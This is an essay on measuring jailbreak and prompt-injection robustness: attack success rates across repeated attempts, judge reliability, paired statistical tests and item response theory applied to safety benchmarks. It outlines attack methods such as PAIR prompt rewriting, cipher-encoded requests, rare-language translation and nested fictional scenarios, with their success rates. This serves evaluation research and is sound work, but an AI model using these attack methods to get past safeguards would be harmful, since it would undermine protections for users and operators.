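Developers now publish some results for several numbers of attempts. Gray Swan, a security firm, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on its Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a set of attacks collected earlier from a public competition. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. VentureBeat described these as results for coding environments, but Anthropic's system card, its report on testing the model, gives separate, much lower figures for coding.

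| Attempts | Reported | If all goals were equally hard | If 63% of goals broke on 7.5% of tries and the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The assumption that all goals are equally hard and attempts are independent predicts the success rate fairly well at ten attempts but badly at 100. Among goals not yet broken, the chance of success averaged about 4% per attempt from the second attempt to the tenth, and about 0.65% per attempt after that. One would expect this drop if the easier goals broke first.

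The last column fits all three figures with only two kinds of goal. That doesn't prove that 37% of the goals are unbreakable, because a goal that breaks once in 5,000 tries would look the same at this number of attempts. Three points can't show whether the curve flattens or keeps climbing after 100 attempts, which matters a lot to anyone facing a patient attacker.

In its coding tests, Anthropic used Shade, an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan that learns from the target's weaknesses. The results below are for models without extra safeguards. "Extended thinking" means the model reasons at length before it acts.

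| Model | 1 attempt | 200 attempts | 200 attempts if equal and independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 4.5, standard | 0.7% | 17.5% | 75% |
| Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 17.7% | 70.0% | Almost 100% |
| Sonnet 4.5, standard | 29.9% | 87.5% | Almost 100% |

Opus 4.5 has a lower attack success rate than Sonnet 4.5 at both one and 200 attempts, but the size of the gap depends on the number of attempts. With extended thinking, Sonnet's rate is about 60 times as high as Opus's at one attempt and seven times as high at 200.

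The formula 1 − (1 − p)^K doesn't strictly apply to an attacker like this, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. The exact version is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K), where p₂ is the chance that the second attempt succeeds given that the first failed, and so on. Learning raises the later chances. They fall when the easy goals are achieved early, leaving the harder ones, and when the attacker gets stuck on an idea that doesn't work. A curve of success rates shows only the net effect, which in the coding tests was clearly to lower the later chances.

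Learning from failed attempts can also work better than making independent ones, at least over a few attempts. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested PAIR, an attack in which a second model rewrites the prompt after each failure. With the most successful template for instructing the second model, PAIR succeeded on 24% of 100 goals against Mistral 7B in one round and 69% within three. Three independent rounds, each with a 24% success rate, would have reached 56% at most. With only 100 goals, chance may explain part of the difference, but the other two templates also exceeded their corresponding limits on this model.

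A safeguard can look helpful at one number of attempts and useless at another. Anthropic also tested models that operate a computer, with and without additional safeguards. For Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, the safeguards cut the one-attempt rate from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the 200-attempt rate rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. All the 200-attempt rates in this test are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were only 14 scenarios and the increase came from one of them. The safeguards probably slowed the attacker down without stopping it, rather than making Sonnet more vulnerable.

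### Newer models

Figures for later Claude models use different attempt counts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, citing Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), reports a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan prompt-injection test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can be compared as far as attempt count goes, since both had 15. Comparing 2.0% with Opus 4.5's 33.6% at ten attempts would be a mistake unless the attacks were the same.

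A reported success rate can also leave unclear how many attempts it covers. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the system card for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8, and adds "200 attempts/scenario". If 0.41% were the share of scenarios that broke, the test would need at least 240 scenarios, so it is more likely the share of single attempts that worked. If so, and if the attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 attempts could break anywhere from 0.41% to 56% of the scenarios, depending on how evenly the successes were spread across them.

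The relevant number of attempts depends on the attacker. VentureBeat contrasts a phishing campaign, which reaches millions of people once each, with a state that tries thousands of variations on one target. One-shot ASR suits the phishing campaign and best-of-K suits the state, with K depending on how much each attempt costs and how soon the target's operator notices. Best-of-K also assumes that the attacker can recognize a success. An attacker who wants a model to send them a password will know when it has worked, but one who gets 392 sets of technical instructions may not know which is right.

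### Counting a goal as broken if any version of an attack works

Most attacks have adjustable parts, such as a template or the number of rounds, and a paper's headline figure often comes from a single setting. Maple and colleagues want researchers to report two other measures alongside an attack's best result. Union coverage is the share of goals that at least one tested setting achieves. Variant sensitivity is the gap between the best setting's ASR and the average ASR across settings, divided by the best ASR. It is 0 if all settings work equally well and close to 1 if only one of them works.

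With three rounds of PAIR on Mistral 7B, the best template broke 69% of the goals, and the union of the three templates reached 88%. Maple and colleagues conclude that the templates are complementary, meaning that they break different goals, but the figures don't establish this. With one round, the three templates broke 19%, 17% and 24% of the goals. If their successes were unrelated, the union would be 49%, and it was 48%. Running one template three times might produce much the same union, but the study ran each setting only once. Comparing the union with an equal number of runs of the best setting would separate the effect of using different templates from that of repeated sampling.

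A second attack in the study illustrates the problem better. It teaches the target a code through examples and then makes the request in that code. The researchers tried 36 settings on Mistral 7B. The best one broke 81% of the goals, and at least one setting broke each goal. But the best setting left all 26 letters of the alphabet unchanged, so the request after the examples was in plain text. Six settings did this, differing only in the number of examples, and together they broke 95% of the goals. Much of the combined coverage therefore comes from making nearly the same plain request six times.

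The sensitivity measure also depends on the list of settings. It was 0.80 across all 36, and Maple and colleagues say the headline figure overstates typical performance by a factor of five. It would be 0.19 across the six settings without a code. Most of the other 30 rarely worked, so including them lowered the average success rate. Like any average over attacks, the measure means little without a justification for the list.

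Union coverage is still useful to a defender who wants to know which goals an attacker could achieve by trying a list of known methods. The list of achieved goals is more informative than the percentage. Union coverage can't measure how much effort the attacker would need.

### Requiring a success to repeat

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, propose counting a jailbreak prompt as a success only if all k checks return a harmful verdict. They had found that a prompt from an attack with a published ASR of 80% might work on only five of ten tries.

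If each of k independent attempts at a goal succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all succeed is p^k. With p at one half and ten attempts, these are 99.9% and 0.1%. Averaged over many goals, the first score approaches the share of goals that can break at all as k grows, and the second approaches the share that break every time. The first suits an attacker who needs one harmful answer. The second better suits someone who wants to publish a prompt that others can rely on, or build a product on it, although even they would probably accept a prompt that works nine times out of ten.

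Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks on five open models. Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The order of the attacks stayed the same. The paper gives the number of prompts as ten in one place and 1,000 in another, so it is hard to tell how precise these figures are.

The drop came from the judge changing its verdicts, not from the models changing their answers. With the judge's temperature at zero, so that it always gave the same verdict on the same response, the success rate was identical for one verdict and for ten. Setting the judge's temperature to zero would therefore remove this noise at no extra cost, but it wouldn't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

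## Six models on HarmBench: resampling the prompts and rewording the judge

A different sample of prompts or a different judge would give each model a somewhat different score, even when every goal gets a single attempt. Suppose model A fails on 10 of 100 harmful prompts and model B fails on 16 of the same 100. To claim that A is safer, the testers need to know how much the 6-point gap could change with another 100 prompts from the same source.

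The simplest calculation treats the two scores as independent samples. A rate p measured on n prompts has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 3.0 points for A and 3.7 for B. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two errors, or 4.7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about −3 to +15 points. Because the interval includes zero, the results are compatible with B being slightly safer. If the two rates stayed the same, excluding zero would take about 240 prompts.

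### What pairing adds

This calculation doesn't account for both models having answered the same prompts. If A and B tend to fail on the same ones, an unusually hard sample raises both scores and leaves the gap much the same. A paired comparison accounts for this by using the difference between the models on each prompt. Prompts on which both fail or both refuse add nothing to the gap.

| Both fail | Only B fails | Only A fails | 95% interval for the gap | p-value |
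|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | +1.3 to +10.7 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | −0.1 to +12.1 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 16 | 10 | −3.9 to +15.9 | 0.33 |

The scores are 10% and 16% in every row, but only the first row gives good evidence that A is safer. In the last row, the models fail on entirely different prompts, so pairing makes the interval slightly wider. A reader who sees only the two percentages can't tell which row applies.

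The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which exactly one of the two models failed. If the models were equally safe, each would be equally likely to be the one that failed. In the first row, the same model failed on all six of these prompts, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The software library described in *evalci* (2026) includes this test for pass-or-fail results and reports a bootstrap interval for the gap alongside it.

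The bootstrap computes an interval by simulation. A program draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the gap and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. In the paired version, the program keeps both models' results for each prompt together. The method also works for quantities with no simple formula, such as the ranking of six models.

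Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests of ability such as coding and mathematics. Pairing typically reduced the variance of the gap to about that of one model's score, which is roughly half of what the independent calculation gives. If that also held for harmful prompts, the interval in the example would run from about −1 to +13 points.

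Wang also distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to a model answering the same question differently each time. Testers can reduce the second kind by averaging several answers per question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two typical models have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

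Near-duplicate prompts, such as AdvBench's 24 requests about bombs, need a further correction because their results tend to rise and fall together. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for this correlation. A bootstrap can also account for it by resampling whole groups of related prompts.

Comparing many models also raises the chance of finding a difference where none exists. Six models form 15 pairs. If all six were equally safe and the 15 tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one pair differed significantly at the usual 5% threshold. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) tested six open models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about which model is better need paired tests and a correction for the number of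 comparisons.

Statistical tests often can't distinguish models with similar scores. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied four tests to seven pairs of leaderboard models that were within 2 points of each other. For six of the pairs, none of the tests found a significant difference. For the seventh, one version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 and another gave 0.054.

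Safety researchers rarely run such tests. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 papers on the safety evaluation of language models. Only 10% used any statistical method to analyze attack success rates further, even counting descriptive measures such as precision and recall, and fewer still used tests that account for chance variation.

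A bootstrap shows what might happen with more prompts of the same kind, but not with prompts of a different kind. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four benchmarks for AI agents and measured how well the four rankings agreed. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than the 0.25 that four random orderings would average. The benchmarks covered three risks, including prompt injection and misuse by the user, so a model may really be safer against one than another. Even so, a narrow interval on one benchmark would have been little help in predicting a model's rank on the others.

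### Twelve wordings of the judge's instructions

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested the effects of both the sample of prompts and the wording of the judge's instructions. Six models each answered the 400 requests in HarmBench once, with no jailbreak. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every answer 12 times, each time with differently worded instructions. The instructions either told the judge to assess each claim in an answer separately or asked for a single overall verdict, and they either gave the judge the role of an expert or did not. Zhang wrote three versions for each of the four combinations, all with the same definition of harm.

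| Model | Lowest rate of harmful answers | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Most of the variation came from small changes in phrasing. Among three versions with the same structure and role, DeepSeek's rate differed by as much as 20.1 points.

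The rankings changed much less than the rates. Zhang compared them using Kendall's tau, which measures how often two rankings agree on which member of a pair comes first:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

Identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones score −1. With six models, swapping two adjacent models gives 13/15, or 0.87. The average across all pairs of wordings was 0.89, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 0.80 to 0.96, so two wordings disagreed on average about the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models.

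Zhang calls this moderately unstable, but *Benchmark^2* (2026), which scores a benchmark's stability by the average tau between resampled rankings, counts anything above 0.7 as high. Zhang's published rates fit high stability better. Ignoring ties in the rounded figures, the order from safest to least safe was MiniMax, GPT-4.1, Kimi, Sonnet, GLM and DeepSeek under nine of the 12 wordings. Sonnet and GLM changed places under two wordings, and Kimi and Sonnet under one.

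A stricter wording raises the scores of most models together, so the rates can change this much while the order stays the same. The order is reliable only if every model is judged with the same wording. DeepSeek had a higher rate than Sonnet under all 12 wordings, but its lowest rate, 13.3%, is well below Sonnet's highest, 21.9%. Two laboratories that each wrote their own instructions for the same judge could easily rank these two models in the wrong order.

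Zhang then combined the two sources of variation by drawing 1,000 bootstrap samples of the requests. A pair of models counted as reversed in a sample if their order differed between any two wordings. GLM and Sonnet reversed in 83.6% of samples, Kimi and Sonnet in 67.9%, and GPT-4.1 and Kimi in 55.8%. A pair counted as reversed even if only one of the 12 wordings gave a different order from the rest, so a new test with one randomly chosen wording wouldn't necessarily have an 84% chance of reversing GLM and Sonnet.

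DeepSeek's position as the least safe model was stable, and no other model swapped places with it in more than 1% of samples. Zhang says MiniMax's position as the safest was stable too, but in the paper's own figures MiniMax and GPT-4.1 swapped places in 51.5% of samples. MiniMax was reliably among the safest two. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found a similar contrast on tests of cybersecurity knowledge. Standardizing how the tests were run produced 35 moves of three or more places in the rankings. Each move kept its direction in at least 97.7% of bootstrap samples, but neighbouring models' scores often overlapped.

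The wording mattered most for copyright requests, where the share of answers judged harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points across the 12 wordings. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and harassment didn't vary, because the judge never found a harmful answer. Copyright answers are often hard to classify, for example when a model paraphrases a protected text.

Copyright requests make up a quarter of the set, so a 39.6-point swing in that category moves the overall rate by about 10 points. The overall rate moved by about 12 points on average across the six models, so most of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from copyright requests, which some studies that use HarmBench leave out.

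Zhang ran a second experiment with three judge models, and the average tau fell to 0.74. GLM-5 marked 14.2% of answers harmful, compared with 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax, but these rates can't be compared directly because each judge received different wordings. GLM-5 got the ones under which Sonnet had recorded its highest rates, about 17% on average, so GLM-5 was more lenient than Sonnet on the same wordings.

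All these results use the same set of answers. Each model answered each request once, at temperature 0, and the bootstrap resampled only the requests, so the study doesn't test whether a fresh set of answers would change the ranking. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) varied the random seed and temperature, and found that using a single answer to classify a prompt as one the model refuses or complies with gives the wrong result for 7.6% of prompts. For models close together in the ranking, such as GPT-4.1 and MiniMax, which were never more than about 5 points apart, this variation between answers could matter as much as the judge's wording.

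### Equally safe models with different scores

Zhang had no human labels, so the study shows that the wordings disagree but not which one is most accurate. To find out what a judge's mistakes do to a score, one needs two error rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly marks as successes. If α is the true success rate and each goal gets one attempt, the expected score is:

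E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The first term counts the successes the judge catches and the second counts its false alarms. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR for two models, the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is smaller but keeps the models in the same order as long as the judge does better than chance.

The order can change if the error rates differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but their expected scores are 0.46 and 0.60. By the formula, the judge's TPR and FPR must be 0.76 and 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The judge misses more successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second, which creates a 14-point gap between two equally vulnerable systems. Adding prompts would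 not remove this bias, and would only narrow the bootstrap interval around the wrong gap.

Judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a rule-based judge and GPT-4 both often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. They also cite evidence that language models favour their own answers when judging. This may be a concern in Zhang's study, where Sonnet was both the judge and one of the six models tested.

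If the error rates are known, one can solve the formula for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, an old one from medical screening, with error rates estimated from human-labelled answers. In the example above, the correction gives both systems a score of 0.5. But testers might save money by labelling only the first system's answers and using the same error rates for both. The second system's corrected score would then be (0.60 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60, or 0.73, widening a false gap of 14 points to 23.

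Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers and considerably better on Qwen's. With separate error rates for each model, the same formula no longer gave a confidently wrong result, but its interval was too wide to be useful. A different estimator correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

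### Eight attacks under three judges

The same problem affects comparisons between attacks, because each attack produces its own style of answer. Nguyen and colleagues ran their eight attacks on three models with 50 requests each, then scored the answers with the refusal-phrase judge, the trained classifier and a language model that followed the StrongREJECT rubric. The table gives averages over the three models for four of the attacks.

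| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated refinement by a second model (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Nested fictional scenario (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from Vicuna that the classifier's selection step had chosen, and 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help the attacker. At least for this attack, the third judge's low score is much more accurate.

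The rubric judge may still be wrong in other cases. Nguyen and colleagues did not check its accuracy against human labels, and the Qwen3 model that applied the rubric also wrote the persuasive rewordings, which it scored highest. The classifier scores translation much higher than the rubric judge does and persuasion much lower, so no single adjustment could convert one judge's scores into the other's.

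The order of two attacks also reversed when the researchers changed how many attempts each one got. On Vicuna, DeepInception originally got one answer per request and succeeded 32% of the time under the rubric judge. An attack that rewrites the request ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded 64% of the time. When the researchers gave DeepInception five answers and cut the rewriting attack to one search, DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%.

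Both gaps are too large for the choice of 50 requests to explain. But the researchers did not repeat the full runs, so random variation in the searches could account for some of the change. Rewriting lost both starting points and attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how much each mattered.

The choice of judge matters even more when there are many attempts. When the team sent Llama 2 each unmodified request 100 times, the success rate was 100% with the refusal-phrase judge, 50% with the rubric, and about 42% in an informal check by hand. The ranking of models varied less across judges than the ranking of attacks did, and Vicuna had the highest average success rate under all three judges.

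### Why judge error depends on the corpus

Automated scanners send a model many known attacks and report a success rate for each type, and judge error varies widely between types. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) ran 25 attack categories from Garak, a widely used open-source scanner, against three models. It scored the same answers twice, once with Garak's own judges, which are mostly simple rules, and once with a language model. The two sets of scores disagreed on between 1.3% and 97% of answers, depending on the category. Disagreement exceeded 5% in 22 of the 25 categories and 50% in six.

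A third judge, GPT-5.2, served as the reference for the 22 unstable categories. It matched the first author's labels on 93% of 200 answers. Garak's judges agreed with GPT-5.2 72% of the time and the language-model judge 89% of the time, although Garak's agreed with it more often in four categories. Erez and colleagues estimate that a reported success rate can be off by up to 33% in either direction. This is an upper limit, because false alarms and missed successes partly cancel out. The uncertainty depended mainly on the type of attack and was similar for all three models.

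This means that the make-up of the corpus affects the judge's overall accuracy. In the weighted average that makes up a success rate, the rate for each kind of attack includes the judge's errors on that kind:

ASR = w₁[TPR₁α₁ + FPR₁(1 − α₁)] + … + wₘ[TPRₘαₘ + FPRₘ(1 − αₘ)]

Here α₁ is the true success rate of the first kind of attack, and w₁ is its weight in the corpus. Because the weights multiply the error rates, changing the mix of attacks also changes how much the judge's mistakes contribute.

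Suppose a corpus contains plain-language attacks with a true success rate of 20% and translation attacks with a true success rate of 5%. The judge detects 90% of the successes of each kind, but it also mistakes 2% of failed plain-language attacks and 40% of failed translation attacks for successes.

| Share of translation attacks | True success rate | Judged rate | Corrected with error rates from the first corpus |
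|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 24% | 17% |
| 80% | 8% | 38% | 34% |

As the share of translation attacks rises, the true rate falls by half while the judged rate rises by more than 50%. Reweighting the judged rates to match real attackers without first correcting the judge could therefore move the score in the wrong direction.

Correcting for the judge's errors first doesn't help if testers measure those errors only on the corpus as a whole. In the first corpus, the judge's overall FPR is about 11%, and the correction gives the true attack success rate. In the second, the same correction gives 34% when the true rate is 8%, because most of the failed attacks are of the kind that the judge gets wrong, so the same judge has a higher average error rate.

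Studies with human labels show the same dependence. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* tested six judges on two sets of labelled answers, one with refusals and one without. Most judges' precision, the share of recorded successes that were real, was much lower on the set without refusals, where the JailbreakBench judge's precision was 64.7%. Only 22% of the answers in that set were real successes, which lowers precision even if a judge's error rates stay the same. The ranking of the judges by accuracy was broadly similar on both sets.

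*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers to 100 HarmBench requests, covering five attacks and four models. Judge accuracy varied with the attack, the model, the type of harm, and combinations of these. On unmodified requests, for example, HarmBench's own judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. In one comparison, correcting for judge precision moved the Best-of-N attack from the highest success rate to the lowest.

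These figures exaggerate how inaccurate the judges are in ordinary use. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the easily classified refusals. The correction also removes false alarms without adding back the successes that the judge missed. The results are still good evidence that the errors differ enough between attacks to change how the attacks rank.

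Ambiguous answers make a ranking more dependent on the judge. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of small language models, found that the models' ranking on HarmBench changed considerably depending on how the testers counted ambiguous verdicts, whichever of two judges they used. The ranking was fairly stable on Simple Safety Tests, where fewer verdicts were ambiguous.

The safest approach is to estimate the judge's errors separately for each combination of attack type and model, correct each success rate, and then apply the weights. With six models, eight attacks and 100 labelled answers per combination, testers would need 4,800 labels, and the estimates would still be rough where real successes are rare. To reduce the labelling, testers could label a small sample from each combination, find where the judge is unreliable, and report those attacks separately.

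## Item response theory: separating model robustness from prompt difficulty

Even with a perfect judge, a model's attack success rate goes up when the prompts are harder to resist. Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different exam papers, because 60% on a hard paper may take more knowledge than 75% on an easy one. Exam boards often handle this with item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates question difficulty and pupil ability together, and so puts all the pupils on one scale.

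Telling a harder exam from a weaker class requires the exams to share some questions or some students. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) gave some students exams written by AI and others exams made up of questions from standardized tests. It used answers to a pre-test as "anchor items" to link the two groups. If two groups do equally well on the anchors but one does worse on its own exam, that exam was probably harder.

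### The two-parameter formula

To apply IRT to safety, researchers treat models as the pupils, prompts as the questions and a safe response as a correct answer. The most common version for this purpose, the two-parameter logistic model or 2PL, is:

chance of a safe response = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ is the model's latent safety. A higher value means safe responses are more likely.
- b is the prompt's difficulty. A model with θ equal to b responds safely half the time.
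- a is the prompt's discrimination, or how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones.

A model whose robustness θ is one unit above a prompt's difficulty b responds safely 73% of the time if a is 1 and 95% of the time if a is 3. Only the difference between θ and b matters, so the scale has no natural zero. Researchers usually assume that θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models.

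Suppose testers give model E only easy prompts and model F only hard ones. All the prompts have a = 1, and the testers know each prompt's difficulty because other models have answered both sets.

| Model | Easy prompts (b = −1) | Hard prompts (b = 1) | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 73% safe (measured) | 27% safe (predicted) | 0 |
| F | 95% safe (predicted) | 73% safe (measured) | 2 |

The raw scores are identical, but F is much safer. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) used simulations to compare IRT with simple averaging in situations like this. The simulated data came from the 2PL formula, so the comparison shows how well IRT works when its assumptions hold, which may not be the case for real models.

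*Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same raw score on the same prompts can also get different values of θ. Suppose ten prompts all have difficulty 0, but five are sharp (a = 2) and five are blunt (a = 0.5). A model that responds safely to four sharp prompts and two blunt ones gets a θ of 0.57, while a model that responds safely to two sharp prompts and four blunt ones gets −0.05, even though both scored six out of ten. The estimate depends on the sum of a over the prompts with safe responses, so a works as a weight. Whoever built the corpus determines the weights in an ordinary attack success rate, but in IRT the weights also depend on which models the researchers used to fit the formula.

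### Six benchmarks and up to 82 models

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the 2PL separately to six safety benchmarks. It used existing HELM Safety results for four of them and counted a response as safe only if the judge had put it in the highest safety category. The other two, SafetyBench and WMDP, are multiple-choice, and running 29 models on them cost about $100.

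They estimated a and b with stochastic variational inference, a fast approximate method. It starts from assumptions about which values are likely, including that a is always positive, and adjusts the estimates over 1,000 rounds to fit the observed responses. They then chose the most probable θ for each model, assuming beforehand that θ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Ranking the models by θ gave almost the same order as ranking them by raw score. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was between 0.97 and 1.00 on every benchmark. This shows that the fit produced no strange rankings, but such close agreement is expected when every model has answered every prompt. It doesn't test whether IRT can compare models that answered different prompts, which is the main reason to use it.

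The formula also reproduced the share of models that responded safely to each prompt. The typical error ranged from 0.8 percentage points on Anthropic Red Team, a set of adversarial dialogues written by people, to 3.8 points on WMDP. Spagliardi and colleagues note that they checked this on the same responses they used to fit the formula. Because each prompt has its own b, the formula can match the share for each prompt even if it is wrong about which models fail.

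### Choosing the next prompt

A prompt that nearly every model handles safely provides little information about how robust any of them is. In the 2PL, the Fisher information from a single prompt is a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a safe response. This is highest at P = 50%, where one prompt provides about as much information as 25 prompts with the same a and P = 99%.

An adaptive test starts with a guess at the model's θ, gives the model the most informative prompt for that value, updates the estimate from the response and repeats. Spagliardi and colleagues took their procedure from *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which had used it to test ability. They set aside ten models at a time, calibrated the prompts on the rest and checked how well a short test reproduced the ten models' ranking on the full benchmark. The table shows the shortest adaptive test that reached a correlation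 of 0.90, and the correlation for the same number of random prompts.

| Benchmark | Models | Prompts | Adaptive test length | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
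| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | Not reached by 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Adaptive selection saved the most prompts on AIR-Bench, where a few prompts have much higher discrimination (*a*) than the rest. On HarmBench it was no better than random selection. On SafetyBench, random selection passed 0.90 with about 556 questions, while adaptive selection never reached 0.90.

The team also built fixed subsets, which can be run on every model without adaptive software. The best IRT-based method added one prompt at a time, choosing the one that most reduced total uncertainty about the calibration models. At the lengths in the table, these subsets usually did slightly worse than the adaptive test, scoring 0.88 on AIR-Bench and 0.87 on Anthropic Red Team.

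*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah et al., 2026) found a larger benefit on HarmBench with a bigger group of models. Ten adaptively chosen prompts estimated full scores on HarmBench and two other benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random prompts. The advantage shrank quickly as the tests got longer, and by 50 prompts, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

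### 19 models near the top of HarmBench

A benchmark is saturated when many models score close to the maximum. Spagliardi and colleagues report that θ still separates such models. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models scored above 0.95, but their θ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. On HarmBench, 19 models scored between 0.95 and 1.00, and their θ also varied widely.

Those 19 models each gave at most 20 unsafe responses out of 400. A simplified case shows what happens to θ at that end of the scale. In this case, all 400 prompts have a = 1 and the same difficulty, and the prior assumption about θ is left out.

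| Unsafe responses | Raw safety score | θ − b | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 0 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 95% | 2.9 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 99% | 4.6 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 99.5% | 5.3 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 99.75% | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 100% | Infinite | Undefined |

The logistic curve stretches the top of the θ scale, and the standard error grows there too. Near the middle, one more unsafe response lowers θ by 0.01, while at the top, going from one unsafe response to two lowers it by 0.7. A model with 20 unsafe responses and a model with one are about three standard errors apart, so the data distinguish them, as the raw counts would too. A model with four and a model with one are only 1.2 standard errors apart.

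A model with no unsafe responses has no finite θ estimate unless the researchers assume a prior, and the estimate then depends partly on that prior. Judge errors also matter more for such a model. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses, a perfectly safe model would have about four responses marked unsafe.

Spagliardi and colleagues give a formula for the standard error but don't report standard errors for these 19 models, so the wide spread doesn't show that HarmBench can rank them reliably. HarmBench probably separates the top of the group from the bottom, but many models with adjacent ranks may be indistinguishable.

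The high correlations for short tests don't show that these tests can tell the safest models apart, because the correlations cover the whole range of models. A model that responds unsafely to 2% of prompts has a 71% chance of passing all 17 prompts in a random set, and would then tie with a model that never fails. Testers need harder prompts to tell the safest models apart. None of the 82 models scored above 0.95 on AIR-Bench.

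### Does θ depend on the corpus?

If the formula is right, a model's θ does not depend on which prompts the testers choose, apart from chance error. This would solve the weighting problem, but only if the fit is sound, one dimension is enough to describe safety, and each prompt has the same a and b for every model.

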